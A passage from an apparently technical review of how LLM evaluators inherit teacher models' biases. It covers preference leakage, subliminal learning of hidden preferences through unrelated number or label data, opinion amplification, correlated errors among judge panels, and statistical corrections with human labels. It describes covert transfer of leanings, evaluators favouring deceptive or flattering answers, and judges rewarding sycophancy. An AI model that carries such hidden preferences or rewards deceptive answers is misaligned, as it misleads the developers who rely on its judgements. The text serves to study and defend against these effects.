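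The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends heavily on the filtering threshold. A threshold of 5 gave 39.1%, but thresholds of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%, both lower than rewriting the feedback without filtering. Liu and colleagues suggest that a low threshold leaves too many bad labels and a high one leaves too few examples. The first explanation doesn't fit well, since keeping every label worked better than a threshold of 0. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even the best version preferred GPT-4's deceptive answer in about six out of ten pairs.

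### Preference leakage

A teacher model's preferences can also bias its evaluation of assistants trained on its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from versions of these models without chatbot training, because that training might already have included text from other models. The three teacher models then compared the resulting assistants in pairs.

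For two evaluators $i$ and $j$ and the assistants trained on their text, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{i,i} - a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{j,j} - a_j}{a_j}\right).$$

Here $w_{i,i}$ is the win rate that evaluator $i$ gives its own assistant, and $a_i$ is that assistant's average win rate across the two evaluators. If each evaluator gives its own assistant 62% and the other evaluator's assistant 38%, the score is 24%.

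With Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen assistants showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that most pairs of evaluators favour their own assistants. But the score doesn't show which evaluator in a pair is responsible. If GPT-4o judged two equal assistants fairly and Gemini gave its own assistant a 70% win rate, the score would still be 21%. Since only the pairs with Gemini have high scores, Gemini may have caused most of the effect. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that neither can favour its own assistant over the other's.

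An evaluator may also judge an assistant that learned from a related model. Li and colleagues distinguished three kinds of relationship and measured each with GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral assistants.

| Relationship between the evaluator and the model that wrote the training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
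| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an earlier series, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, GPT-4o or Gemini wrote text to train one Mistral model, which then wrote the text to train a second. The original evaluator favoured the second model almost as much as the first. The effect was weaker within model families partly because the models were less similar, but the evaluators from the earlier series were also weaker, and noisier verdicts would lower the score too.

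The evaluators could not reliably identify answers from their own assistants. GPT-4o was right 41% of the time on single answers and 52% on pairs. Yet a small trained classifier correctly identified in 82% of cases which of the three models had taught an assistant, compared with 33% for guessing. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. In a similar test of self-preference in *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues cut the bias of one Llama model from 18.7 to 7.2 points by rewriting answers in a uniform "attractive" style. The effect therefore seems to depend more on recognisable writing habits than on the evaluator recognising the author.

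The score was 23.6% when the assistant learned to copy the teacher's text, but only 5.2% when the teacher chose between two existing answers and the assistant learned from those choices through DPO. These models were assistants, not evaluators, but the result fits the evidence that written feedback passes on more of a teacher's preferences than verdicts do. Mixing in text from people or other models also reduced the score. It fell roughly in proportion to the share of the evaluator's own text, but no share was low enough to remove the effect entirely.

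These scores show only that evaluators disagree. To test whether the favour was undeserved, Li and colleagues used human labels on answers from models trained on GPT text, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred these answers 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model's. Changing the prompt did not help, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference only to 15.6 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. The test had no control evaluator unrelated to GPT, so part of the 17.8 points may reflect a general preference for fluent answers. Another precaution is to use unrelated evaluators for training and testing, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does.

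None of these experiments used a trained evaluator as the judge, so they did not test the case in which one teacher supplies both the evaluator's training judgements and the assistant's training text. If the evaluator has learned to favour the teacher's style, it will probably favour the assistant for copying that style. Using the evaluator as a reward model would then push the assistant further towards the teacher's style.

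### Evidence from 2026 teachers

No published study appears to have repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment with a teacher model from 2026. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students pick up their teachers' value preferences from task data, but its students were not evaluators. For preference leakage, the closest test with recent models was small and found no effect.

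DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to write 4,000 examples of coaching for dental hygiene students. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then scored the models' answers, with GPT-6.1 Sol as a control. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude text, the gap between the two evaluators' scores should have grown with the number of training examples. The results did not meet the study's criterion for this effect, which had to be clear in both models. Two other evaluators, from the same families as the trained models, also did not meet the criterion for favouring models from their own families.

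This is weak evidence that newer models are free of preference leakage. Every assistant in the study had learned from Claude's text, so a preference that had reached full strength by 1,000 examples would not have shown up. Many scores were also close to the maximum, so favouritism could have raised them only slightly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is related to the model that wrote the data, but Li and colleagues had found much less leakage between related models than when the same model filled both roles. A stronger test would train a second set of assistants on GPT text and have both evaluators compare the two sets directly.

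## Preferences passed on through unrelated training data

Careful reading of a teacher's labels can reveal some of its preferences, for example if its feedback keeps praising citations. But a teacher may also have preferences that don't appear in its labels. Suppose a developer uses a teacher that leans towards one political party, and uses it only to judge recipes and algebra. An evaluator trained on those labels might still acquire the leaning, even though a reviewer who read every label would find nothing political.

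### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model can acquire a preference from unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student start from the same model. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence of transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of topics.

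Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, built artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These still passed on a substantial part of the preference, so the student does not need to decode a message. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a possible mechanism, in which the instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector by training on the numbers. This would explain why a shared starting model helps, since the same vector may mean something else in a different model.

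The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from training, compared with 9% before training. Without that prompt, it mentioned wolves in 13% of its answers. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. The dependence on the prompt is less reassuring for evaluators than for chatbots, because developers usually run a trained evaluator with the prompt it was trained on.

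Testing a student only for the teacher's exact preference can miss part of the transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

### Training on two groups' survey answers

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) studied opinions instead of favourite animals. The researchers chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on eleven mixes of the two groups' answers, raising the first group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The training data included reworded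 versions of half the questions (the covered questions) and omitted the other half.

The agreement score measures which group a model sides with. If the first group's share of the training answers is $p$, and the trained model matches the first group's majority answer on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, the score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans towards the larger group than the training data did:

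$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5,\\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

For example, a Llama model trained on 60% Democratic answers had an agreement score of 0.72, amplifying the Democratic lean by 12 points. With 40% Democratic answers, the score was 0.26, amplifying the Republican lean by 14 points.

The researchers compared five training methods, which all began by training the model to imitate the answers. Some continued with DPO or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. The table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and the three pairs of groups.

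| Training | Covered questions | Questions not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | +15.4 points | −5.0 points |
| Imitation, then DPO | +16.5 points | −6.6 points |
| Imitation, then GRPO | +8.9 points | −7.7 points |
| Imitation, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 points | −10.3 points |
| Imitation, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 points | −8.8 points |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and method amplified the larger group's share. On the other questions, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but by less than the training data did, which is why those scores are negative. Adding five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question reduced amplification only slightly.

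Part of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would be counted as choosing it every time and score 1.0. When the researchers scored the full probabilities, amplification fell for all five methods but did not disappear. An evaluator that returns only its most probable verdict can hide minority views in the same way, even if the training data included all the minority's votes.

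Training the models to reason before answering largely removed the amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote reasoning to support each group's answers, and the models learned to produce similar reasoning first. Their agreement scores then stayed close to the mix of answers in the training data, but a model trained mostly on one group's answers still sided mostly with that group.

### The same leanings after training on ordinary tasks

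The researchers then used some of these models as teachers. For each pair of groups and each training method, they chose one Llama teacher that leaned towards the first group and one that leaned towards the second. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets: WinoGrande (which of two things a sentence refers to), MMLU (academic knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Smaller students trained only on these answers and then took the opinion survey. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are students of the two opposed teachers, the preference gap is

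$$\Delta_{\text{pref}} = \text{Agr}(S^+) - \text{Agr}(S^-).$$

| Model | Gap on questions covered in the teachers' training | Gap on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Student, OLMo-2-1B | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Student, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Student, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |

The students acquired between 2% and 13% of the teachers' gap. The average gap was positive for every student, dataset, pair of groups and training method, and this consistency is better evidence of transfer than the size of any one figure. When the researchers repeated the opinion training with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, so a gap of one or two points between two individual students would be weak evidence of transfer.

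It is less clear that the students acquired opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the opinion-trained models' leanings mostly reversed too, so these models had partly learned to favour high or low option numbers. The WinoGrande answers could easily pass on this bias. The teachers were right on only 54% of these two-option questions, and individual teachers chose option 1 between 13% and 95% of the time.

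The paper reports in response that transfer also occurred with MMLU, where the options have letters, and with GSM8K, where the teacher writes out a solution. Simple copying of option numbers therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the survey still used numbered options in a fixed order, so the students could have indirectly acquired a habit of choosing certain positions. Giving them the survey with the options reversed would help to distinguish such a habit from a transferred preference.

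The students' results also raise doubts about the mechanism. The OLMo student's gap was as large as the Llama student's or larger, even though OLMo comes from a different family. If the transfer worked as it did in the number experiments, the Llama student's gap should have been clearly larger. Broad training questions may allow transfer between families, as Hu and colleagues suggest, or the students may have learned something simpler than a value.

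### Learning only from an evaluator's scores

An evaluator may pass on a preference to a student model just by choosing between the student's outputs. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an evaluator that favoured a particular animal choose between number sequences written by a student built on the same model. Training on these choices could make the student favour that animal too, though the effect varied between animals.

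In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this with GRPO, a method often used to train language models. A student model with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The evaluator was a copy of the student's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made higher-scoring lists more likely. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

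Training also changes a student for reasons unrelated to the animal, so Kim and Choi ran each experiment in pairs. One student's evaluator liked sloths, for example, and the other's liked lemurs. Let $B$ be the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" in answers about favourite animals. The measure of transfer is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{sloth}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur}}\right),$$

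where each $\Delta B$ is the change in $B$ over 80 training steps under one of the two evaluators. Changes common to both students cancel out.

The 48 conditions combined two student models, two ways of adding the preference, two types of training data (words or numbers) and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two conditions because the student too rarely produced valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the 48 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a false alarm. Six of the 17 used only numbers.

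The effects were small. A typical $S$ of 0.035 means the odds of "sloth" over "lemur" differed between the two students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If one student was equally likely to name either animal, the other would name the sloth about 52% of the time. Across the 17 conditions, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. Kim and Choi checked the students' actual choices of animal in 12 conditions and saw a shift in two, but neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

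### Four stages of transfer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, and transfer can fail at any of them.

- Emission: the evaluator's preference has to affect its scores. Evaluators gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and the animal also affected whether they favoured larger or smaller numbers.
- Absorption: the favoured lists have to be ones that move the student towards the same animal when they become more likely.
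- Transfer: these small pushes have to add up during training. The student's writing changes as it learns, which can weaken or reverse the effect.
- Behaviour: the change has to reach the answers that the student gives. An increase in the probability of "sloths" may not affect a student that answers "Sloth".

For the first training step, the expected change in $S$ is roughly proportional to

$$\operatorname{corr}(d, k)\,\sigma_d\,\sigma_k.$$

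Here $d$ is half the difference between the two evaluators' standardised scores for a list, and $k$ is how far the student moves towards the first animal when that list is made more likely. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_k$. If the evaluators agree on the score of every list, $\sigma_d$ is zero and emission fails. If their disagreements are unrelated to $k$, the correlation between $d$ and $k$ is zero and absorption fails.

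This explains the results with evaluators from other models. When Kim and Choi used an evaluator from the other model family, the animal still affected its scores in 45 of the 46 conditions. But the evaluator favoured different lists, and its preferences had a correlation of at most 0.12 with those of the student's own model. No condition met the threshold for transfer, and neither did any of sixteen tests with 8-billion-parameter evaluators, some from the student's own family. A weak effect may have escaped detection, but the pooled results clearly show less transfer than with the student's own model.

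Kim and Choi also provide good causal evidence that the evaluator's preference produces the effect. In two conditions, they gave both students the average of the two evaluators' scores, and the transfer disappeared, although training still changed the students as much as before. However, "preference" may be too strong a word for what passes between the models, because the animal's name itself seems to account for part of the effect. Of six conditions, transfer occurred in five when the evaluator's prompt expressed love for the animal, in three when it expressed hatred, and in two when it only mentioned the animal.

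The direction of transfer is not always predictable either. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with evaluators that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, they established transfer in six of twelve conditions, but in two of those six the student moved away from the evaluator's preference. The students' implied choices between two descriptions of their own manner shifted by at most one percentage point.

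### Whether this applies to trained evaluators

No one appears to have tested whether a trained evaluator acquires a teacher's hidden preference from labels on unrelated material. The students in these experiments were general models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers examined the students' favourite animals, opinions or manners. Models that name cats as their favourite animal slightly more often may not give higher scores to answers about cats.

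Most distilled evaluators also do not share a base model with their teacher, and subliminal learning is most reliable when they do. Prometheus and JudgeLM, for example, learned from GPT-4 but started from open models. The risk is probably higher when an evaluator trains on its own earlier judgements, as TRACT does, or when the teacher is a larger version of the student. However, Kim and Choi did not detect transfer from larger models in the student's family, which suggests that belonging to the same family may not be enough.

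Other features of evaluator training could make transfer easier. Developers often use far more labels than the 10,000 examples common in the number experiments. They also train on written reasons, which can reflect a teacher's habits in many more ways than a verdict can. Coarse labels do not necessarily prevent transfer. Kim and Choi's evaluators gave finely graded scores, but transfer did not detectably change in the two conditions where the researchers replaced those scores with simple rankings.

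The closest evidence on trained evaluators concerns the influence of the base model, not the teacher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data in the same way. Researchers comparing evaluators with different base models could therefore easily mistake the base model's influence for the teacher's.

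A direct test would need two versions of one teacher model that differ only in a leaning, such as party preference. Both would judge the same answers to questions unrelated to politics. Researchers would then train evaluators on each set of judgements, starting some from the teacher's base model and others from a different one. Each evaluator would compare pairs of political answers of equal quality, with each pair shown in both orders. Training separate evaluators on verdicts alone and on verdicts with reasons would show whether the verdicts or the reasons pass on the leaning. An evaluator trained on a neutral teacher's labels would serve as a control.

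Such a test would also need many test pairs and several training runs for each set of labels. If the effect were about four percentage points, like the larger student gaps in the survey experiment, detecting it with 80% probability would take around 2,500 test pairs per evaluator. Fewer would be enough if the two evaluators agreed on most pairs.

Developers could examine the statistics of a training set as well as its content. Hu and colleagues built a method that searches for the system prompt under which a model would be most likely to produce the data. In the number experiments, it found a prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. In some settings, the method also found the preference in data that had not changed the student. But it needs access to the model's weights, so developers could not run it on a closed commercial teacher. They could still test the finished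 evaluator for political or other leanings and compare it with the base model it was trained from.

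## Combining human labels with labels from several models

Developers can't find every preference that a teacher model might pass on, but they can make an evaluator less dependent on any one teacher by adding labels from people, other models or both. Each of these methods relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

| Method | What the developer does | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sends some examples to people and the rest to a teacher | Visible features of an example show whether people or the teacher will judge it better |
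| Several teachers | Combines labels from different models | The models have different biases |
| Consensus | Moves each evaluator towards the group's average | The average is closer to the truth than most evaluators are |
| Separation | Tests the trained evaluator with a model other than its teacher | The testing model doesn't share the teacher's biases |
| Correction | Estimates an evaluator's error rates from a small set of human labels | The human labels are right on average |

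### Routing examples to people or to a model

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router called HyPER that decides which answer pairs need a human label. They developed it on MultiPref, where every pair has a GPT-4 label and human labels, so they could assemble any mixture of the two sources without collecting more labels.

Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, an earlier summary of the work, explains how the router chooses. It compares whole mixtures instead of deciding on each pair separately. The researchers train reward models on various mixtures and record their scores on RewardBench. For each mixture, they also count the pairs of each kind that people labelled, such as pairs with long prompts or with similar answers. A quadratic regression then learns to predict the score from these counts:

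$$\hat R = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j c_j + \sum_{j \le k} \gamma_{jk}\, c_j c_k.$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of human-labelled pairs with feature $j$, and the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ terms are fitted coefficients. The squared terms allow the benefit of human labels to shrink or reverse as their number grows. HyPER uses the regression to predict scores for many new mixtures without training a reward model on each, then picks the mixture with the highest predicted score.

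On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Miranda and colleagues report that the best mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than either source alone, and that the method also worked on preference datasets the predictor was not trained on. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. They suggest that simple cases don't need human labels and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

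The RewardBench gain comes partly from HyPER selecting mixtures for their predicted score on that benchmark. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the advantage was 2–3%, which is probably a better guide to what a developer would gain elsewhere.

A higher benchmark score doesn't show that an evaluator is less biased. If a preference for polished answers lowers an evaluator's accuracy by 30 points on 5% of the test pairs, its overall score falls by only 1.5 points, which a modest improvement on the other pairs would offset. Liu and colleagues' evaluator improved on ordinary tests while becoming more biased towards GPT-4's answers. In the 37% mixture, GPT-4 still supplied almost two thirds of the labels. A developer could have HyPER predict a score that also penalises known biases, but this wouldn't address any bias missing from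 that score.

### Three teachers with independent and correlated errors

Suppose three teachers each choose the better answer 80% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

Now suppose that on a random half of the pairs, all three react to the same feature of the answers and give the same verdict, which is still right 80% of the time. On the other half, they err independently. Across all pairs, their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is right about 85% of the time.

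| Teachers | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, correlation 0.5 | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, independent errors | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 90% | 85% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 9 | 98% | 89% | under 0.001% | 18% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% | 0% | 20% |

When teacher models make correlated errors, a unanimous verdict from nine of them is less reliable than one from three. Nine models seldom all agree when they judge independently, so a developer who keeps only their unanimous labels would mostly keep response pairs on which the models share a reaction.

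A common summary of this problem is the effective number of teachers. If $n$ teachers' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average vote is as noisy as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent teachers. With $\rho = 0.5$, three teachers are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8, and no number of teachers is worth more than 2.

Voting can also strengthen a bias that all the teachers share, as it does with crowdworkers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude each chose flattering answers about 80% of the time. If their choices varied independently from pair to pair, a majority of the three would choose the flattering answer about 90% of the time, by the same calculation as for accuracy above.

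Some developers rotate teachers instead of taking a vote. *BiasGRPO* (2026) used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet in turn to label data for a reward model that detects social bias. An evaluator trained on such labels learns roughly the average of its teachers' biases. If one of three teachers scores numbered lists 0.6 points too high and the other two score them fairly, the average bias is 0.2 points, but it stays at 0.6 if all three make the same error. AGDe-Judge, which corrects a teacher's judgements with a second model, likewise can't remove a preference that both models share.

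### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a tempting wrong option would attract people too. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies.

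LLM evaluators also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent evaluators. Their majority label was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

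Taking only the best model from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a larger loss on legal questions, where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. However, a developer needs trusted labels to identify the best model, so a vote can still be safer without them.

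Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on the three sets of sentence questions. This comparison favours people because the human majority defines the right answer. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as the right answer, and a model that interprets the sentence properly is marked wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer evaluators on 400 RewardBench pairs.

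| Panel | Average accuracy of its members | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet a vote among them was only about a point more accurate than their average. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but no more accurate on this benchmark. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was 71.3% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

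Errors in the benchmark could explain part of the 0.56. When a reference label is wrong, evaluators that judge the pair correctly all appear to make the same mistake. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the evaluators independently made real mistakes on 5% of pairs, their measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the open models, but those models made so many real mistakes that a few bad labels could make little difference.

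Agreement between models is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. Two evaluators that both misjudge a pair of answers must prefer the same one, but two models that both fail at a mathematics problem can give different numbers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), training a model on its own solutions that matched the consensus of other models raised its MATH-500 score by 4.5 points. Using the true answers to select solutions raised it by 5.5 points, and using the model's own most common answer raised it by 1.5. Each figure comes from one training run, but the result suggests a panel of models can replace an answer key fairly well on such problems.

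Varying evaluators' prompts and rating scales may also reduce the errors they share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under one prompt did not make errors independent. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of evaluators that could also differ in their prompts and rating scales had less bias than groups that differed only in the model. A developer could similarly give each teacher model a different rubric, but would lose the uniform format that helps make distilled labels consistent.

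### Pulling evaluators towards their consensus

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agreement between evaluators as a training signal. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged one another's answers. Each evaluator's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model, a score from chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. UDA is a small neural network that adjusts how much each verdict changes the ratings. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the evaluator's own, which may indicate self-preference. The network learns to bring each evaluator's ratings closer to the average of all ten, so its training needs no human labels.

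On 100 new prompts, the spread between evaluators' ratings fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human ratings of the ten models rose from 0.65 to 0.81. With only ten models, a single correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The simple average of the ten original evaluators' ratings had a higher correlation, 0.89. A developer who can run all ten would therefore do well to average them, and UDA seems most useful for improving one evaluator that will later run alone.

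The evaluators that were already good gain the least, and according to the paper, the best may become slightly less accurate. Suppose three evaluators overrate a model by 0, 60 and 90 points. Their average error is 50, and moving each evaluator halfway towards it gives errors of 25, 55 and 70. The accurate evaluator is now wrong, and the total error is still 150 points. If the errors had been −60, 0 and 90, the same step would have reduced the total from 150 to 80. By the paper's theorem, moving towards the consensus never increases the total error, but it reduces the total only when evaluators are biased in opposite directions.

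A version of UDA without the information about the evaluator's own answers produced even closer agreement, but its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value. The paper acknowledges that UDA could reinforce a bias that most of the evaluators share, such as one towards long answers.

### Testing with a different model from the teacher

Testing a trained evaluator against scores from a model other than its teacher can expose quirks it copied from the teacher. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, a February 2026 study, applied this to ranking children's stories by how well they reflected a given culture. It used scores from Llama-3.1-8B for training and scores from Yi-1.5-9B only for the final test.

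The study trained a teacher model on Llama's scores, giving it the request and the story together. It then trained a simpler student model on the teacher's outputs. The student turns the request and the story into separate lists of numbers and compares the two lists. The table shows how well each method ordered the top five stories, as judged by Yi, where 1 is a perfect order.

| Ranking method | Score under Yi |
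|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Teacher | 0.577 |
| Llama's scores, used directly | 0.689 |
| Student | 0.771 |

The study's explanation is that the teacher learned Llama's quirks, while the simpler student could learn only the broader pattern. Distillation might remove errors in this way, much as the linear models of Goldberg's clinicians left out the clinicians' lapses. But a simple student would drop a complicated quirk more easily than a simple one, such as a preference for long stories.

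This result is weak evidence that distillation removes a teacher's quirks. The teacher did no better than random order, so it is unclear how the student could have learned a good ranking from it. Llama's own scores did much better, which suggests that the teacher failed to learn what was useful in them. The paper also describes the student in two incompatible ways, as a model the researchers trained on the teacher's outputs and as an existing model they did not fine-tune. If the second description is right, no distillation took place. The student's reported advantage over random order is also inconsistent, at 0.384 in the significance test and 0.200 in the main results.

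Using separate models for labelling and testing can reveal only biases that the testing model doesn't share, and choosing a testing model from another company may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Benchmarks can also undermine this separation. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because some of its correct answers are verdicts that models such as GPT-4o and Claude agreed on.

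### Correcting error rates with human labels

A small set of human labels can show how often an evaluator is wrong, and the developer can then correct its results on a much larger set. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, describe this for an evaluator that marks answers as failures. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If a share $\theta$ of all answers are failures, the evaluator flags a share

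$$q = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)\cdot\text{FPR},$$

so the true failure rate is

$$\theta = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose people check 200 answers and find 50 failures. The evaluator flagged 30 of those 50, so its true positive rate is 0.60. It also flagged 6 of the 150 good answers, so its false positive rate is 0.04. On another 10,000 answers, it flags 18%. The corrected failure rate is (0.18 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.25, or 25%, compared with the raw 18%.

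This estimate has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, because both error rates come from few examples. The 200 human labels alone also give 25%, with a smaller standard error of 3.1 points. Prediction-powered inference reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points using the same data. It adds the average difference between the human and evaluator labels on the small set to the evaluator's rate on the large set, giving 18 + (25 − 18) = 25%. Shen and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within plausible ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods. Estimating the rates separately for cases in which the evaluator was more or less confident reduced it by up to 30%.

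These corrections only partly reduce the need for human labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites a result that the corrections can at best halve the number of human labels needed when the evaluator is only as accurate as the model it judges.

The error rates also have to hold for the answers being evaluated. If an evaluator misses more failures in its teacher's answers than in other models', applying the same correction to every model will still leave the teacher's score too high. Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore recommend a separate calibration for each pair of evaluator and evaluated model. A corrected average also doesn't show which of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong, so a model trained on those verdicts would still learn the evaluator's mistakes.

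Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply a correction during training instead. At each step, a reward model learns from human labels on a few pairs, the teacher's labels on the same pairs, and the teacher's labels on many others. The weight $a$ on the human labels determines how much of the teacher's bias remains. At $a = 1$ the correction removes the bias on average, but the few human labels make each step noisy. With a very large supply of teacher labels, the best weight is

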